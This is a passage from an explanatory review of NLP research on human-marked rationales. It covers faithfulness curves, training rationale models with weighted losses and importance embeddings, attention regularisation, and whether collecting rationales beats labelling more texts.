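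A dropped word goes back to the rest of the text, so the model sees it again in the comprehensiveness test. If that one word is enough for the model to recover its prediction, comprehensiveness falls quickly. If the word is useless without its neighbors, comprehensiveness falls slowly. Combining the two curves gives four patterns:

| Pattern | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | What it suggests about the rationale |
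|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Drops fast | Drops fast | Most words carry information of their own |
| Redundancy | Drops slowly | Drops fast | Several words make the same point |
| Irrelevance | Drops slowly | Drops slowly | Many words make no difference |
| Dependency | Drops fast | Drops slowly | Words are informative only in combination |

If a film review calls the acting "superb" and the script "brilliant", its rationale is redundant, since either word alone is enough to show that the review is positive. The rationale for how many friends Susan called is dependent, since the answer requires both "She called all of her friends" and "She has five friends".

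Whether rationales were redundant or dependent varied roughly by type of task. They were redundant in Movie, WikiAttack and SST, which ask for a judgement about a single text, and especially so in Movie. They were dependent in E-SNLI and MultiRC, which ask how two texts relate. The MultiRC result fits the dataset's design, since Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, designed its questions to require information from more than one sentence.

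FEVER is harder to classify because the 2020 paper is inconsistent about it. Both of FEVER's curves drop fast. In the text, Carton and colleagues interpret this as irrelevance, but their table of patterns lists two fast drops under brevity. Brevity is more plausible, because if many of the words in FEVER's rationales were irrelevant, dropping some of them at random would do little harm and sufficiency would fall slowly. Carton and colleagues suggest that FEVER differs from MultiRC because FEVER's evidence is one continuous stretch of text rather than several sentences that depend on each other.

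The curves have limits as a diagnostic tool. No numerical cutoff separates a fast drop from a slow one. Random dropping also breaks up sentences, so a fast fall in sufficiency could partly reflect the model's trouble with unfamiliar text. In MultiRC and FEVER, the rationale includes the question or claim, so some of the dropped words come from it. If the remaining words no longer make the question or claim clear, the model will do badly however good the evidence is.

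*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) describes a related test on Llama 3 and Mistral, both much larger than RoBERTa. The test masks a rationale's words in order of their effect on the prediction, largest first, instead of dropping them at random. Rationales that the models gave for their own answers were at least as faithful as human ones overall. On a dataset of longer texts, the models' preference for the correct answer fell and then partly recovered as more words were masked. The recovery suggests that words in long texts interact in ways that a smooth curve would miss.

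### Missing words and extra words

A model that learns to mark rationales will make mistakes, so it helps to know which ones matter most. In 2022, Carton and colleagues corrupted human rationales and measured the effect on accuracy. Dropping marked words lowers *recall*, the share of human-marked words that the model still sees. Adding unmarked words lowers *precision*, the share of the visible words that a person marked.

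On MultiRC, human rationales remained beneficial until about 40% of their words were removed, and adding words did little harm. This tolerance for missing words is surprising given how dependent MultiRC's rationales appeared to be in 2020. But the two tests measure different things, because a model can lose much of its confidence, which lowers sufficiency, and still choose the right answer.

Missing words mattered much more in FEVER and E-SNLI, which needed recall above 90%. E-SNLI's rationales average only five words, so missing one usually lowers recall to about 80%. In the example of the man on the couch, missing either "sits" or "laying" would remove half of the contradiction.

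These results suggest that a model should generally mark too many words rather than too few, and Carton and colleagues built this idea into their training methods. The exception was the adapted model on E-SNLI, for which adding words did more harm than removing them. Label leakage would explain this. If the model has learned that a first sentence with no marked words means "neutral", marking a single word there is enough to remove that clue, even though no evidence is lost.

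## Training models on human rationales

If a model predicts better when a person has marked the evidence, training it to pick out the same evidence might make it more accurate on unmarked texts. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced this idea in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, using film reviews and highlights that later became the Movie dataset. They deleted highlighted phrases from each review and trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to be less confident about the shortened review than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

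Neural networks proved harder to improve. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) trained RoBERTa to retrieve explanations of earlier examples and use them as input alongside each new text. This raised accuracy by about 37 percentage points on an artificial number-counting task, but not significantly on E-SNLI or on two datasets about relations between people, places and things. They argue that an explanation can help only if it lets the model infer something it could not infer as well from the text alone. The accuracy tests on human rationales suggest that MultiRC meets this condition and FEVER barely does.

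### The rationale model

In 2022, Carton and colleagues started from a *rationale model*, the existing two-part design of extractor and predictor, with a BERT network for each part. It works as follows:

1. The extractor reads the full text and gives every word a score.
2. The model adds random noise to each score and converts the result to a mask value between 0 and 1, usually close to one end. A strict choice of 0 or 1 would block training, because a small change in a score would usually leave the mask unchanged.
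3. The model blends each word's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) with the vector of BERT's standard placeholder for a hidden word. A mask value of 1 leaves the word intact, and a value of 0 replaces it with the placeholder. In MultiRC and FEVER, the question or claim always stays visible.
4. The predictor assigns a label to the masked text.

During training, the model compares its label with the correct one and its mask with the human one, then adjusts both networks. After training, it needs no human rationale. The baseline loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

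Loss = label loss + (λ / L) × Σ word loss(mᵢ, m̂ᵢ)

L is the number of words, mᵢ and m̂ᵢ are the human's and the extractor's mask values for word i, and λ sets how much the rationale matters compared with the label. The word loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the extractor gave to the human's choice. If a person marked a word, a mask value of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a mask value of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. An unsupervised version of the model replaces the rationale term with a penalty for marking many words.

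Rationale models sometimes collapse into marking everything or nothing. Training the predictor on full texts first seemed to reduce this problem.

The baseline loss treats all words alike. In MultiRC and FEVER, people marked less than a quarter of the words as evidence, so an extractor that marked nothing would still label more than three quarters of them correctly. But it would be useless, since leaving out evidence generally does more damage than including extra words.

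### Four changes to the training

Extra weight on rationale words makes it more expensive to miss one:

Loss = label loss + (1 / L) × Σ (1 + w × mᵢ) × word loss(mᵢ, m̂ᵢ)

Carton and colleagues tried values of 0, 2 and 4 for w. With w = 4, an error on a human-marked word counts five times as much as an error on any other word, so the loss of 2.30 in the example above becomes 11.5. This pushes the extractor to mark more words. The paper's formula leaves out λ, although the experiments varied both weights.

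With whole-sentence selection, the extractor averages its word scores across each sentence, makes one choice for the sentence, and applies it to every word:

score(sentence) = (sum of its word scores) / (number of its words)

Having the extractor select whole sentences matches the human rationales in MultiRC and FEVER, which are made up of sentences. It also prevents the extractor from dropping a name from an otherwise useful sentence. The change does not apply to E-SNLI, where people marked individual words.

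Importance embeddings tag words without hiding any of them:

tagged word = word vector + m̂ᵢ × rationale tag + (1 − m̂ᵢ) × non-rationale tag

The two tags are vectors that the model learns during training. The predictor still receives any crucial word that the extractor misses, and it can learn how much weight to give the tags. Carton and colleagues found that they also had to train the predictor on human rationales, because tagged text is unlike anything BERT has processed before.

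Selective supervision skips human rationales that do not lead the model to the right answer:

Loss = label loss + c × (λ / L) × Σ word loss(mᵢ, m̂ᵢ)

Here c is 1 if the predictor gives the correct label from the human rationale alone, and 0 otherwise. The model learns from the text's label in either case. About a quarter of MultiRC's human rationales fail this test, and ignoring them was meant to leave a cleaner signal.

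### Results of the search

Carton and colleagues trained a model for every combination of three values of w, three values of λ, and each of the other three changes on or off. That made 72 models each for MultiRC and FEVER, and 36 for E-SNLI.

| Dataset | Plain BERT | Unsupervised rationale model | Supervised baseline | Best model | Best model's gain over BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 71.2% | 3.1 points |
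| FEVER | 90.2% | 88.3% | 90.7% | 91.5% | 1.3 points |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 88.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 0.4 points |

Only the gains on MultiRC and FEVER are statistically significant. The supervised baseline did worse than plain BERT on two of the three datasets, so simply training a model to copy human rationales can reduce accuracy.

The best models also matched human markings more closely. On MultiRC, the extractor found 78.4% of the human-marked words, up from 52.9% for the supervised baseline, and its precision rose slightly. On FEVER, the best model's accuracy was 91.5%, almost the same as the 91.6% it reached when given the human rationales, so imitating the annotators better could hardly raise it.

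The paper does not state whether the best model was chosen by accuracy on validation data or on test data. Validation loss determined when each model stopped training, but choosing among the finished models is a separate step. Picking the highest of 72 test scores would favor models that happened to suit the test set. The significance test corrects for multiple comparisons, but the paper does not specify how many.

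This matters most for E-SNLI, where the gain is tiny. The MultiRC gain looks more reliable because it doesn't depend on any one of the changes. The best models scored 70.6% without whole-sentence selection, 70.8% without extra weight on rationale words, and 71.0% without importance embeddings. Selection could have inflated these scores too, since each is the highest in its group, but all are well above 68.1%.

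Carton and colleagues also used regression to estimate the effect of each change on accuracy. The table gives the coefficients in percentage points and marks the statistically significant ones with an asterisk.

| Change | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on rationale words | +1.7* | +0.7* | +0.5 |
| Whole-sentence selection | +1.5* | +0.1 | Not applicable |
| Importance embeddings | +1.2* | +0.6* | −1.0* |
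| Selective supervision | +0.4 | −0.6* | −3.2* |

Extra weight on rationale words was the only change with a positive coefficient on all three datasets, though the best FEVER model did not use it. Importance embeddings had a negative coefficient on E-SNLI, but the best E-SNLI model used them. The best E-SNLI model without them, which was able to hide words, scored 89.9%. It seems to have hidden almost none, since its extractor had 100% recall and 20.2% precision, roughly what marking every word would produce.

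### Whether the model relies on the words it marks

The best model for each dataset used importance embeddings, which makes its rationales harder to interpret. These embeddings tag words as marked or unmarked but leave the whole text available to the predictor, so its prediction may not depend on the tags. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that such rationales provide only a "weak guarantee" that the marked words affect the prediction. Hiding the unmarked words gives a stronger guarantee, because the predictor cannot use them. On MultiRC and FEVER, the best models that did this were only 0.2 and 0.1 points less accurate.

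A good rationale does not guarantee a correct prediction, as an example from FEVER shows. The claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. Pictures. According to the passage, the company agreed in 2005 to co-produce and co-finance films with Warner Bros., and has been a subsidiary of the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group since 2016. The human rationale leaves out the part about Wanda Group, which is the best evidence against the claim. The best model improved on the annotator by marking that part, but still predicted that the passage supports the claim. The predictor would have had the sentence about Wanda whether or not it was marked, so the error was in how it used the evidence.

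Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested reliance directly for a simpler training method without an extractor. The method adds a loss that compares the human rationale with the classifier's own measure of word importance, such as the attention weights in its last layer. They trained a version of RoBERTa on SST snippets and tested it on other kinds of review. Guiding attention raised average F1 from 91.0 to 93.1 on Movie and from 91.2 to 91.9 on IMDB reviews, but made no difference on SST. Part of the improvement came from fewer training runs turning out badly.

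They then tested whether the training had made the human-marked words more important to the model. Their score is 100 when every marked word ranks above every other word, and 50 is chance. With words ranked by the attention weights that the training had guided, the score rose from 35.6 to 78.6. With words ranked by DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through all the layers, it went from 58.5 to 58.4. The training had changed the last layer's attention but had little effect on which words drove the prediction.

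Ferreira and colleagues forced a real change by guiding attention across all the layers and requiring a close match with the human rationales, which raised the DecompX score to 76.9. But F1 fell to 89.6 on Movie and from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST. They conclude that relying more on the marked words does not seem to be what improves performance on new kinds of review. The experiment covers one model and one task, and its training rationales came from the SST algorithm rather than directly from annotators, so it doesn't rule out a benefit on a task like MultiRC.

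### Other tasks and models

Kamp and colleagues guided last-layer attention in BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo on 14 versions of classification tasks. Average F1 improved on six to eight of them, depending on the model. The largest gain was for ModernBERT on HateXplain, where F1 rose 22% from a low 0.499. None of the models gained noticeably on E-SNLI, in line with the 2022 result.

Their most promising result for BERT was on detecting whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. When the test topics were absent from the training data, rationales raised F1 from 0.692 to about 0.79, a factor of 1.14. When the topics were the same, the factor was only 1.01. A plausible reason for the difference is that rationales keep a model from relying on topic-specific words. But the other three models did worse with rationales on new topics, and with only three runs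 per setup, small differences are unreliable. BERT's gain also isn't evidence that it relied more on the marked words, because Ferreira and colleagues found this training method to be superficial.

Rationale supervision has also helped a much larger model. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, built a system on LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, to detect moral themes such as care and loyalty. The system learns to mark rationales and gives the marked words more weight when it combines the words into a single representation of the text. Like importance embeddings, this leaves unmarked words visible. To isolate the effect, they also trained the system without rationale supervision:

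| Test data | F1 without rationale supervision | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Reddit comments | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Short moral scenarios | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Debate arguments | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| News articles | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Everyday social rules | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The largest gain is also among the least certain, because there are only 132 scenarios. The evidence that the system relies on the marked words is better here than for guided attention, because deleting those words lowered its confidence by 0.25 with rationale supervision and by 0.04 without it.

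### Rationales or more labels

Even when rationales help, annotators might do more good by labelling extra texts. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, made this comparison on cancer pathology reports, where the task was to identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer started in. They used each rationale as a separate short training text with the same label as its report. Accuracy for their two models was:

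| Training data | Base model | Model with phrase-level attention |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| The same reports plus 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| The same reports plus 96,679 other reports | 0.903 | 0.908 |

Metzner and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. They added rationales as separate texts, which is not the method that worked on MultiRC, but supervising individual words and guiding attention both did worse in their preliminary experiments.

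Rationales may add little to what a model can learn from pathology reports. A base model trained on reports with the rationales deleted reached 0.881, so the remaining text contained almost all the evidence it needed. The sample is also unusual, because specialists supplied highlights when they disagreed with an automatic system's diagnosis.

The comparison matches the number of items but not the work involved. A rationale averages 14 words and a report almost 600, and someone who has just read a report to label it can highlight a phrase fairly quickly. Zaidan and colleagues found that most annotators took roughly twice as long to mark rationales and labels as to mark labels alone. By that estimate, 800 film reviews with rationales take about as long to annotate as 1,600 without. Training on the 800 gave an accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 88.5% for the 1,600, a small advantage for rationales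 that might not hold up elsewhere.

Zaidan and colleagues also found that annotators don't need to mark rationales in every review. Accuracy was 91.7% with rationales for half of the 1,600 reviews and 92.2% with rationales for all of them.

### Choosing which rationales to use

If only some rationales are worth having, it would help to know which. Selective supervision was an attempt to find out during training. Carton and colleagues expected the extractor to become better at reproducing helpful human rationales, meaning those from which the model predicts correctly, and no better at reproducing the rest. Instead, it became worse at both:

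| Dataset | Selective supervision | Accuracy | F1 on helpful rationales | F1 on other rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Off | 71.2% | 59.3 | 57.2 |
| MultiRC | On | 71.0% | 56.2 | 54.1 |
| FEVER | Off | 91.5% | 79.0 | 72.5 |
| FEVER | On | 90.6% | 61.2 | 57.0 |
| E-SNLI | Off | 90.1% | 61.2 | 48.0 |
| E-SNLI | On | 88.8% | 49.0 | 44.9 |

They suggest that the extractor had too little training data left. This seems unlikely for FEVER, where BERT predicts correctly from 89% of the human rationales, so the filter should have removed only about a tenth of them. The cause may instead be the comparison, which is between the best model with selective supervision and the best model without it. The two may also differ in other settings. On FEVER, the extractor's recall rose from 79.1% to 88.6% while its precision halved, which might happen if one model put more weight on rationale words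 than the other.

The filter also can't distinguish bad rationales from difficult texts. Most of the MultiRC rationales it skips are for questions the model also gets wrong with the full passage, and those are the questions where the model most needs guidance.

Filtering by sufficiency before training was no more dependable. Metzner and colleagues tried two cutoffs and measured the average F1 across cancer sites, which counts rare sites as heavily as common ones. Removing rationales with a sufficiency below 0.2 raised this average from 0.571 to 0.586 for the base model and from 0.617 to 0.620 for the other model. A stricter cutoff of 0.817 improved the base model less and lowered the other model's score to 0.610.

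Kamp and colleagues found no significant relationship between the average sufficiency of a dataset's rationales and how much they helped in training, but with six datasets they could have detected only a very strong one. The results for individual texts were clearer. On the task where each model gained most from rationales, BERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo improved especially on texts whose own rationales had low sufficiency. Filtering out low-sufficiency rationales could therefore remove guidance for the kind of text where it helps most.
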